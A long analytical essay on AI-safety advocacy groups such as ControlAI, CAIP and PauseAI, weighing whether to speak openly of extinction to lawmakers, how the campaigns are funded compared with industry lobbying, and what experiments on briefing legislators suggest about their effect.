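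CAIP and PauseAI US differ most on what to ask for. By asking for moderate measures, CAIP got its edits into bills, but the bills failed and it never found a powerful sponsor for its audits. Green-Lowe thought asking for a ban would end a meeting, but one has been before both chambers since September, without protests anywhere near the scale he expected. He was partly right, since a bill from Sanders and Casar is a long way from a majority, and compulsory audits would probably still attract more Republicans. He may also have been right about what staffers would listen to in 2025.

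Warnings alone have a different weakness because they don't tell legislators how to respond. Staffers had already asked Orpheus for a draft bill, and the members who came to Soares's meeting had heard the warning and wanted to know what to do about it. CAIP had spent two years writing a detailed answer. Before leaving, the former employee compiled a package of its internal documents for anyone who wants to start a successor.

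## Does it help to speak openly of extinction?

When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to several MPs and staffers, they all predicted it would fail. "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it," they told García Martínez, who admits she sometimes believed them. More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed. AI safety advocates have long disagreed about how much of their fear to share with politicians, and ControlAI cites the failed prediction in that dispute.

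### The case for a milder message

Policy experts had given ControlAI similar advice. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour says many of them considered extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can safely discuss in public. Some recommended "current issues" instead. Alfour doesn't name these experts, so his account is the only one of what they said.

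A campaigner who opens with extinction may sound like a crank and never get a second meeting, whereas one who starts with deepfakes or job losses can bring up larger dangers later. The anonymous senior Democrat who disagreed with Jacob Coxon in September 2026 thought that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. If AI hasn't killed anyone in twenty years, lawmakers who signed may also feel foolish and ignore the next warning, even if the danger is still to come.

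A technology founder argues for starting with visible harms in the forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. One precedent is the death of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl whose father spoke out about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than the harm that first drew attention. But the founder is writing about mobilising the public, and makes an exception for Parliament, calling efforts like ControlAI's "critical".

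The Online Safety Act expanded to cover other harms from online platforms, but a law protecting children from AI companions could expand in the same way and still leave companies free to build superintelligence.

### The case for bluntness

The forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* raises this problem more generally. Policymakers who have heard only about bioweapons, or about users bypassing a chatbot's safeguards, will write rules against those things. Once companies solve those problems, the rules won't stop them from training more powerful systems.

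Nate Soares of MIRI thinks milder messages also fail to persuade. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map" in a process that could start within three years.

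Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the danger one actually believes in, so his advice also works for people less pessimistic than he is. One reader who discussed *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong rejected the claim that everyone will die, but agreed that people should state their own views without embarrassment. Soares doesn't ask campaigners to be rude, and he is happy for them to tell a senator that there is no need to agree.

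Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose tougher rules. A friend who helped write the bill took the veto as proof that this was bad advice, since even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares thinks the mildness was the problem. He quotes Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance discussing AI rules as ordinary red tape on a young industry, and says that people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

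A critic on LessWrong replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. The two disagree about whether a bill that fails can still do good, though perhaps not much about a franker bill's chances of passing.

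Soares also cites the reception of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues bluntly that superintelligence would kill everyone. He recalls asking seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one had no time, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, gave qualified praise. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, quotes Shanahan as "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", though he allows that this may be a failure of imagination. Evidently neither his doubts nor the book's bluntness stopped him from endorsing it.

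Alfour also thinks that anyone who works on AI policy and believes in extinction risk is being dishonest if they don't make that belief clear. On this view, a milder statement would be wrong even if it won more signatures.

### What the signatures can show

The MPs and staffers predicted that nobody would sign, and the first signature proved them wrong. A weaker prediction, that the word "extinction" would put off some lawmakers, could still be right. The total of 125 supporters doesn't refute it, because ControlAI never showed a milder text to a similar group. About half of the lawmakers it briefed signed. Two thirds might have signed a statement about "serious risks", or only a third if the vaguer danger gave them less reason to act.

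García Martínez wasn't looking for that comparison. She writes that before acting on feedback, she asks how many people it came from: "Two people? Five? Twenty?" The same question applies to the failed prediction, since she doesn't say how many MPs and staffers made it.

The statement also makes the word "extinction" easier to sign, because it only reports what scientists and company chiefs have said. Soares's experience suggests this matters. His book makes the claim directly, and most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment on it. Some members of Congress praised it privately, but none had agreed to endorse it publicly when he wrote the essay. Politicians may be more willing to pass on someone else's warning than to defend one of their own, though American politics or the greater effort of reading a book could also explain the difference.

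Lawmakers who found the idea absurd may have ignored ControlAI's emails, in which case they don't count against its success rate. Those who came and were unconvinced were usually too polite to tell García Martínez, and a refusal to sign doesn't show whether the word "extinction" was the reason.

Others may have signed mainly because they wanted regulation. Labour had promised it, and an MP who disliked AI for other reasons could accept the statement's first sentence, about extinction, for the sake of its last, about regulation. A critic of Alfour's essay counted 35 MPs among ControlAI's supporters at the time and noted that 33 MPs had signed an early day motion dated 3 February. The critic concluded that quite a few MPs dislike AI and that 35 signatures on a statement against it aren't hard to get. If so, the word "extinction" may have made little difference either way.

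ControlAI's history doesn't settle the question either. Its early campaigns, including one against deepfakes, covered extinction along with many other subjects. It then raised money to concentrate on superintelligence and extinction, but Alfour says it began with traditional methods, with unclear results. By his account, results noticeably improved only when the group adopted the Direct Institutional Plan. It was already concentrating on extinction by then, so the change of subject alone can't explain the improvement.

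A milder message can also make a group seem dishonest. Another critic called the deepfakes campaign misleading and guessed that ControlAI had really wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. Still, a group that campaigns on one danger while worrying more about another invites suspicion about its real aims, and a lawmaker who shared that suspicion would have a good reason to decline the next meeting.

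### Supporters in their own words

Supporters' own writing and remarks are better evidence of what persuaded them. Baroness Berger and Lord Hunt, two supporters who have explained their reasons at some length, both describe a threat to humanity as a whole without using the word "extinction".

Berger told Ahmed that companies were racing towards superintelligence while acknowledging that it could be "an existential threat to humanity". She also talked about national security, Britain's dependence on American and Chinese models, and the attack on Hugging Face, which had just become public. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt quotes Dario Amodei's worst case, in which AI destroys all life on earth. He then cites MI5 and the AI Security Institute, and warns that governments could lose control of their own military systems. He doesn't discuss deepfakes, jobs or other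 present harms.

Both peers attribute the worst outcome to the companies, as the campaign statement does. They seem to have kept the statement's structure but dropped its most controversial word, "extinction". Lord Fairfax went further and asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat.

People who give interviews and write articles are probably among the most committed, though. The critic who counted the MPs also picked five of them at random and searched for what they had said about AI. Only Ben Lake had spoken about superintelligence, in a speech that drew on Apollo Research's experiments. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and the effect of data centres on the climate. Five is a small sample, and a web search can miss a speech. But the result is consistent with ControlAI's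 own count of only 21 public declarations about the danger from the lawmakers it had briefed.

### Message tests on the public

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has run the most relevant experiment. In the Manifund funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group's director planned to divide people among eight conditions, show them different AI harms, and measure their intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the March 2026 trial randomised 3,467 British adults and measured their willingness to act after reading about a harm. Environmental damage scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

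This is a bad result for anyone who hopes to draw people to protests by talking about extinction. How bad is unclear, because the top item scores exactly 100, which probably means the index was rescaled. If so, extinction's score of 14 shows that it came last, but not how many fewer people would act.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, offers some psychological explanations. Centre for Future Generations, which co-wrote the paper, summarises them as mortality avoidance (people avoid thinking about death), exponential growth bias (they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling) and the lack of "self-referential anchors" (they see nothing in their own lives to connect the danger to). An MP has the same psychology as anyone else, but a briefer with 45 minutes can explain exponential growth and find something the MP cares about. Someone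 reading a paragraph in an online survey doesn't get that help.

Organisers' experience is mixed. The technology founder contrasts the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's biggest protest, held in London in February 2026, with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest, so it would be fairer to compare the signatures with the more than 160,000 messages that people have sent to lawmakers through ControlAI, which does talk about extinction.

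A PauseAI organiser who replied to Soares's essay had tried the milder approach, hoping that people who joined for other reasons would come to worry about extinction. But an appeal in a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI got no response, and campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organiser has given up on that approach and now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does. This is one group's experience, and artists may have had better places to take complaints about copyright.

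Other surveys are narrower. The founder also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and America, which bear on some people's worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They found that it raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. In an older test by the research group Rethink, described in *Long-termism vs existential risk*, people preferred the term "global catastrophic risk" to "existential risk", but the test didn't include a message about AI.

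*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the 2023 extinction statement in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates the following year. Many people can accept the word "extinction", but neither poll offered a milder version of the statement, so the results don't show whether the word affected agreement.

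No lawmakers took part in these experiments. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a study by the consultancy Teneo of how to win support for AI in Britain, surveyed 102 MPs, but its randomised part used 2,004 members of the public instead. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) measured attitudes and didn't compare messages. It identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which was mostly about uses such as self-driving cars and surgery.

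### An experiment on lawmakers

To find out how the word "extinction" affects lawmakers' responses, a campaign would need two statements that are otherwise identical. One could be ControlAI's existing text. The other could replace "the risk of extinction from AI" with "serious risks from AI" and keep the same signatories and call for regulation. The campaigners would pair lawmakers by party, chamber and previous interest in AI, then toss a coin to decide which lawmaker in each pair gets which text.

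Legislators should be randomly assigned a version of the statement before they are invited, and the invitation should include that version. The results would then count everyone invited, including those who glanced at the email and deleted it. This would also make the sample large enough to detect smaller differences. If ControlAI had randomized only the roughly 150 parliamentarians it briefed, it could have reliably detected only a difference of at least 23 percentage points or so (with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). With 1,400 invitations, it could detect a difference between 10% signing one version and 15% signing the other. Most British parliamentarians have already heard from ControlAI, but the experiment could be run on American state legislators, of whom there are more than 7,000.

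Signatures alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because Soares's side also claims that softened messages win the wrong kind of support. A year later, the campaigners should ask both groups to back a stronger measure, such as a ban on superintelligence, and record what each lawmaker has said in public. The milder text could easily win more signatures at first but fewer supporters for the ban later. A third version, in which lawmakers themselves say that AI could cause human extinction, would show how much ControlAI gains by attributing the warning to others.

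ControlAI probably wouldn't run this experiment. García Martínez gives everyone the same message because parliamentarians tell each other what they've heard, and Alfour would consider the milder text dishonest if the people presenting it feared extinction. A briefer who believed one text more than the other might also present it better. The experiment would need campaigners who could sincerely present either text, and who would answer truthfully if a lawmaker given the milder one asked whether AI might kill everyone.

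## Who pays for the campaigns, and how do they compare with industry lobbying?

ControlAI publishes its campaign statement, its supporters' names and its draft law, but not its budget or its donors. It had between nine and 15 staff during 2025 and early 2026. Its best-known backer is Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian billionaire who co-founded Skype. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* lists him among the group's backers without naming the others.

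ControlAI may spend about $5 million a year, but this is guesswork based on one remark, the only clue available. Someone who helped write its proposal for a $50 million budget told a commenter that the group could grow a hundredfold. The estimate assumes that this meant growth to the $500 million that the proposal also discusses.

### The $50 million proposal

Miotti and colleagues estimate that a serious attempt at an international ban on superintelligence would cost about $50 million a year, with a range of $30 million to $80 million. The money would pay for 18 people to brief Congress, six more to approach state legislators, and over three times the present effort in Britain. ControlAI would also match its current British operation in every other G7 country and in the European Union's institutions. With another $5 million, it could keep at least one campaigner in almost every G20 country.

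Advertising would cost $16 million. At YouTube's average price of roughly $9 per thousand views, that would buy about 1.8 billion views, close to the 2 billion the plan expects in the United States. Miotti and colleagues think people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. They cautiously estimate that a campaign spread evenly would reach each American adult only about three times, so they suggest showing the advertisements 30 times to a tenth of adults instead. They also assume that 60% of advertising money goes to America, so if the $16 million has to cover other countries too, the American total falls to about 1.1 billion views.

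ControlAI hopes to have 2 million supporters within a year, up from a mailing list of 180,000. About 2% of subscribers currently contact a lawmaker when asked. At that rate, 2 million supporters would send or make about 40,000 emails and calls per request.

The plan's staff numbers add up to nearly 60 people. Even at $200,000 each, they would cost about $12 million, or $28 million with the advertising. The other $22 million would have to cover lawyers, local organisers, and outreach to journalists and religious leaders, but the plan doesn't break it down. Major donors should accept ControlAI's offer to take them through the details.

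Miotti and colleagues estimate that spending $50 million a year would give about a 10% chance of getting the ban, and that $500 million a year would raise it to about 30%. On those figures, spending ten times as much would only roughly triple the chance.

They admit that the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling", but they list six hurdles they considered:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
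- Advertising and other work cost roughly what it expects.
- It shows that its approach works at this scale and can keep raising the money.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most salient in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- Governments stay focused on extinction.
- Enough powerful countries join the ban, or can deter those that don't.

To have a 10% chance of clearing all six, ControlAI would need an average chance of about 68% at each. That seems too high for the last one, which requires either China's cooperation or a coalition strong enough to do without it. The fourth was also still some way from being met in September 2026. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes figures from the pollster David Shor in which AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues by importance to American voters. But it was rising quickly, and had gained as much in one week as in the year before.

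Several forum readers objected to the original title, which included the 10% chance. One asked for evidence that ControlAI could forecast its own results, such as old annual reports with predictions that came true. The authors changed the title, and one replied that two of them had guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers. Their similar guesses are weak evidence, because two colleagues with the same strategy would probably agree anyway. Another reader asked whether the 10% applied to one year of spending or several. The proposal gives the period only as "the next few years", and three years would cost $150 million.

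### American groups' money

Records for the American groups are patchy. In the online database Longterm Wiki, *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* records $1 million that Tallinn gave in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It lists the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund as the recipient, but the evidence it cites names the center itself. The difference matters because American law restricts lobbying by charities much more than lobbying by separate action funds. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, claims that the center has also received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

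Encode, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, is more open about its funding. Encode's *Donate* page lists its main institutional funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and rules out money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at the leading AI companies. The policy doesn't exclude investors in those companies, so Encode can accept Tallinn's money through the fund, since he is an investor in Anthropic but not an executive.

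A group that relies on a few large donors can also disappear quickly, as the Center for AI Policy did in 2025.

### What the public can see

ControlAI's *About Us* describes its British arm as a private company limited by guarantee and its American arm as a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit with no fixed limit on lobbying. Neither has to name its donors publicly. The British company's filed accounts omit its income and spending, according to *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026), a newsletter article hostile to the group.

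| Can the public see... | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' or agency heads' meetings? | Yes, for ministers | No general rule |
| Ordinary legislators' meetings? | No | No |
| Consultant lobbyists? | Yes, if they lobby ministers or the most senior officials | Yes |
| In-house lobbyists? | No | Yes, if lobbying takes at least a fifth of their time |
| Spending on lobbying? | No | Yes |
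| Donors to non-profits that lobby? | No | Usually not |

British records contain almost nothing about the briefings that ControlAI's own staff give to backbenchers and peers, which are its main work. Outsiders know about these briefings because ControlAI chose to report them.

Because of the same gaps, the records omit the technology companies' in-house teams and any meetings they have with MPs. The records can therefore show that companies meet ministers very often, but not that they neglect backbenchers. Canada's registry covers meetings with both ministers and backbenchers, so it would allow a fairer comparison.

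### Meetings with British ministers

British ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies from October 2024 to December 2025, according to lgonza and a co-author. That is about eight a week, compared with about one for ControlAI. The science department accounted for 314 of the meetings, and they put the ratio of industry to other voices there at 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all non-industry voices together had 28. Twelve AI organisations also hired consultant lobbyists, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon using three firms each.

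The figures for the science department aren't quite consistent. If all 314 meetings were with the industry, the ratio to 28 others would be about 11 to 1. A ratio of 8.7 to 1 implies only about 244 industry meetings, which leaves 42 with neither group. The imbalance is large either way. But lgonza and the co-author have ties to ControlAI, and the count depends on a judgment about which meetings are AI-related. Departments publish their ministers' meetings, so a researcher without those ties could repeat the count.

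It would also help to know what the companies asked for, since some meetings were probably about data centres or investment. lgonza and the co-author accept that ministers are supposed to meet businesses. Companies also disagree about regulation. In Washington, Anthropic has concentrated on promoting AI safety and tighter rules, according to TechCentral.ie. The 8.7 to 1 ratio therefore doesn't compare opponents of regulation with supporters.

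Companies can also influence governments outside meetings. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies shape public debate and policy. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Its method would miss anything journalists didn't notice.

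### Lobbyists and election money in America

García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists at four American companies in 2024: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. She took it from a post by a campaigner for more AI safety advocacy, not from the lobbying filings. The total is a poor measure of AI lobbying because Amazon's lobbyists also work on issues such as tax and employment law. OpenAI's 18 is a better guide because AI is its whole business, and it is still far more than the one or two people ControlAI had briefing Congress by the spring of 2026.

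Companies and their investors also pay for election campaigns through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry super PAC in these accounts, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to official filings reported in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. If ControlAI raised $50 million a year, that would be only a fifth of Leading the Future's rate.

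Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake paid for attack advertisements and funded rival candidates to show politicians that regulating the industry could end their careers, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *KI Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*. García Martínez writes that technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million for two new super PACs, which is the amount they hoped to have for the 2026 elections. Super PACs must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, so the amount they actually spent can be calculated from their filings.

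The industry also uses less visible channels. Build American AI, a sister non-profit of Leading the Future, hired an agency for a campaign that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes the campaign, which a journalist exposed after receiving an offer.

Supporters of regulation also hide donors. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI safeguards and funds three super PACs, on the condition that the group not use the money to influence federal elections. But Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors. The group won't name them, even though its top policy issue is accountability and transparency. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more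 transparent about who’s funding them* points out that pro-industry non-profits also conceal their donors, but that Public First Action was the only one of these groups sending money from undisclosed donors to super PACs at the time.

A reader of ControlAI's proposal asked whether heavy funding would provoke the companies into lobbying harder. ControlAI didn't expect much change, since the industry already spends hundreds of millions of dollars. That seems optimistic, because the industry created Leading the Future when most proposed AI laws were far milder than a ban, and companies would have more reason to spend if a ban had a real chance of passing. Money doesn't guarantee success, though. The industry's main goal in Congress was to stop states from passing their own AI laws, and TechCentral.ie reports that it failed twice.

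### Are rich donors buying a hearing for a fringe fear?

Some critics think donors created much of the alarm about extinction. Wojick argues in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All* that philanthropists pay groups to raise the alarm, which then attracts more donations. He repeats a blog's claim that 36 groups have received almost half a billion dollars from Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* makes a similar complaint about Irreplaceable, a campaign that names no donors and pays $2,000 a week to people organising student protests.

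ControlAI doesn't fit this account very well, because it has publicly attacked Open Philanthropy's strategy. Its briefers also present themselves as campaigners, not as a spontaneous movement. The charge applies better to the constituents' emails if ControlAI finds the senders through paid advertising. The senders are real people expressing their own concern, but an MP who gets a dozen such emails may not realise that advertising helped prompt them.

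Other critics think the fear serves the AI companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of existential risk distracts policymakers from proven harms. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get rules that suited it. But Miotti and colleagues cite Anthropic's head of growth as saying that the company keeps trying to make its communications "softer". *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* adds that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing the danger in public, which would be odd if they wanted to spread alarm. This doesn't fully refute the criticism, because executives could still want to control how the warning comes across.

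Both complaints involve Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who stands to make billions from its expected stock market listing, according to *WSJ*, an ERR News summary of a Wall Street Journal article. He believes that a less careful investor might otherwise have taken his place, and he uses his returns to support AI safety non-profits. Anthropic's success may therefore help fund a campaign to ban technology that the company could eventually build.

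*The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* presents this as a conflict of interest. ControlAI wrote the British bill and advised on the Sanders–Casar ban. The article originally said the group had drafted the ban too, but has since been corrected. It argues that the ban would favour Anthropic because it covers systems that can "easily be modified" to become dangerous. Outsiders can modify downloadable models, but not Anthropic's, which the company keeps on its own computers.

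The argument leaves out the rest of the bill. The definition also covers systems that already match human performance, however their developers release them, and the pause would stop Anthropic from training new advanced models. The bill therefore seems an unlikely way to protect an investment in Anthropic. Miotti has also publicly rejected the Anthropic chief executive's call to "pace" AI development.

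ControlAI's defenders can point to its small size and its support from several parties, which both help their case somewhat. A three-person briefing team is an inexpensive way to get a hearing from legislators, and a front for one party would struggle to recruit Conservatives, Labour members and Welsh nationalists. The fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival is also no longer obviously fringe, since 64% of American voters in Shor's polling thought it at least somewhat likely.

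Disclosure is a much weaker defence. ControlAI is open about its aims but not its funding, and without donors' names and amounts, outsiders can't tell how much it depends on Tallinn. Encode, a group in the same field, does name its funders. ControlAI also isn't set up to take small donations, and asks individuals to get in touch if they are considering $100,000 or more. A reader of the $50 million proposal suggested that a mass movement should instead seek hundreds of thousands of people giving $10 to $20 a month. If one in 20 of the 2 million supporters ControlAI hopes to recruit gave $10 a month, the group would raise $12 million a year, about a quarter of the budget it wants.

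## How much of the change can be credited to the briefings?

ControlAI's case for $50 million a year depends on its briefings having caused at least some of what followed. For the case to hold, briefings must win signatures, signatures must lead to action in Parliament, and that action must change government policy. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. A peer might sign after a good meeting and never mention AI again, or a government might change policy because of a cyberattack while ignoring its backbenchers.

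Testing each claim requires a different comparison. To find out whether briefings win signatures, ControlAI would have to brief some lawmakers and only email the statement to similar ones. Testing the claim about parliamentary action requires comparing supporters with equally interested lawmakers who never signed. The claim about policy can be tested by looking at governments that lived through the same events without a campaign, which exist because the AI incidents of 2026 made news everywhere. ControlAI hasn't published the first two comparisons, and the best substitute is a set of experiments that political scientists have run on American legislators.

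### Experiments with briefings

The experiment closest to ControlAI's work took place in the lower house of a southern American state. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) reports the results of briefing 76 members on bills about veterans. He recalls in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he held the meetings himself on behalf of a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. He briefed each member on a random four of the 16 bills. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had explained to them and 8.1% of those he hadn't. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

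One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, and the briefing on it had the opposite effect. About 78% of the members who hadn't heard about the bill from Zelizer cosponsored it, and the rate was 16 points lower among those who had. Good information can evidently reduce support for a proposal, which is a reason for lawmakers to trust a neutral briefer more than a campaigner.

A year later, an outside advocate tried the same thing in the same legislature. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes him as a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who already knew many of the members. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list, while a caucus staffer gave the same information to a different group. Members cosponsored 16.3% of bills without a briefing, 13.5% after one from the advocate and 26.7% after one from the staffer. By chance, the staffer's briefings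 covered some of the most popular bills, and correcting for this cuts the staffer's estimated effect from about 10 percentage points to 4.

The experiment was too small to support Camp and colleagues' conclusion that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists, which would be bad news for ControlAI because its briefers are outside advocates. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) puts the effect of the advocate's briefings at 0.7 points and that of the staffer's at 4.4. Each estimate has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of over 3.5 points. The advocate may therefore have been just as persuasive as the staffer, or neither may have had any effect that year.

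Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators to get them to tweet support for education spending. The first two experiments each covered around 200 legislators, and the third about 100. Almost no legislators tweeted support, and those who received the lobbyists' research were no more likely to do so than those who didn't. Lobbying the same legislators two years in a row didn't help either. These emails resemble ControlAI's cold outreach more than its meetings.

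Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more early on, when someone is setting the agenda or drafting a bill, and may be a poor way to persuade large numbers of legislators to join a coalition. ControlAI has both drafted a bill and built a coalition of 125 supporters. If the suggestion is right, drafting the bill is the better use of its time.

About half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefs go on to sign, far more than in any of these experiments. At least two things besides the quality of the pitch help explain the gap. All 76 members Zelizer approached agreed to meet, so his results include indifferent members, while ControlAI's rate covers only lawmakers who accepted an invitation. Zelizer also told members that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills and tried to avoid social pressure, whereas García Martínez asks for support face to face. So some lawmakers may sign because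 a pleasant visitor asked them to, and would have signed after a much shorter explanation.

The setting may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions by taking their staffers to dinner, but not by meeting the staffers in the capitol building. García Martínez's colleague may therefore have been right to insist on letting the MP buy coffee.

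### Constituents and donors

The evidence that constituents can influence legislators is stronger. In 2011 a consulting firm phoned voters in Michigan, read them a short script about an anti-bullying bill and connected those who were willing to their state legislator's office. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned which legislators would receive these calls. Legislators assigned to receive them were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

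The targets were 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and 65 worked no better than 22. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) suggests that a handful of calls is enough because state legislators seldom hear from constituents on most issues. He expects a smaller effect on more prominent or polarising issues. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that recommends the tactic, an earlier experiment of his in New Hampshire found a larger effect, 20 points from an average of three emails per legislator.

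British constituents have sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's form, or about 15 per MP if they were spread evenly. A 12-point effect would add nearly 80 MPs as supporters, yet lgonza and a co-author credit the emails with only 5 to 10. MPs get a lot of mail, so they may respond to it less than state legislators do. The emails may also have helped indirectly. García Martínez says they made the problem more salient, and some MPs who received them may have signed after a briefing, with their support then credited to the briefing.

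A meeting isn't evidence of influence, and legislators choose whom to meet for reasons unrelated to the argument. Kalla and Broockman, in *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, worked with a liberal campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to each meet about a dozen of its local members. The requests described these people, at random, as either "local constituents" or "local campaign donors". Those described as donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5% of offices, compared with 2.4% for those described as constituents. They got only slightly more meetings overall (48% compared with 43%), so their main advantage was meeting more senior people. The experiment didn't test whether this access changed anyone's mind.

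### Does support spread between colleagues?

García Martínez says that after the first 40 to 50 supporters, interest began to spread from one parliamentarian to the next and growth became "non-linear". Zelizer's two-year study in the southern legislature is a rare test of whether legislators influence each other this way. Most members there shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends they had chosen. Briefing a member raised that member's support for a bill by 4.5 points, and briefing only the officemate raised it by 3.5, or about eight officemates won over for every ten members persuaded directly.

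*When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) found that the direct effect began around week 8 or 9 of a 14-week session, while the effect on officemates appeared around week 10 or even 12. The officemates seem to have watched what their colleagues did and then copied it.

ControlAI's British results look surprisingly similar. By its own figures, about 73 supporters signed after a briefing and 52 signed some other way, or about seven for every ten briefed signers. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the 52 include people who responded to constituents, press coverage or an email from ControlAI. But colleagues' influence could plausibly account for many of them.

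The claim that growth feeds on itself is stronger, because it requires each new supporter to bring in more than one other on average, as in an epidemic. If the average, *r*, is below one, every chain eventually dies out, and each supporter won in a briefing leads to a fixed total of 1/(1 − *r*) supporters, including the original one. If all 52 unbriefed supporters followed a colleague, then the 125 supporters on the list brought in 52 of its members, which makes *r* about 0.42 and the total about 1.7. The list's growth would still depend on how fast ControlAI could hold successful briefings.

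This calculation leaves out colleagues whom ControlAI briefed after a supporter introduced them, so the real *r* could be higher. But it is unlikely to have stayed above one, because support would then have kept accelerating without ControlAI's help. Instead, recruitment slowed in early 2026, when ControlAI was holding fewer meetings and more than 90% of parliamentarians still hadn't signed.

The legislative evidence is also less certain than "eight out of ten" makes it sound. The 3.5-point effect on officemates has a standard error of 1.6, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly 7 points. Zelizer notes that a study using the random assignment of offices in Congress found no consequential influence between neighbours. Friendship may matter more than proximity. If so, García Martínez is right to ask supporters for introductions to colleagues they know.

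Members of Westminster and the southern legislature both have few staff, little time and many subjects to cover, and cosponsoring a bill is a public gesture much like signing the campaign statement. But the southern chamber had only 99 members, and bills to help veterans were popular in both parties. At Westminster, the government controls most of the timetable, and party whips tell MPs how to vote. The finding therefore applies fairly well to a statement that reminds Labour of its promise, but it is a poor guide to how many MPs would follow a colleague into voting for a ban that ministers oppose.

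Lawmakers can also pick up doubts from each other. According to the Niskanen Center, they take cues from their best-informed colleagues. In the House of Lords, these include Lord Tarassenko, who had discussed a moratorium with experts and thought it unenforceable.

### From signatures to speeches and bills

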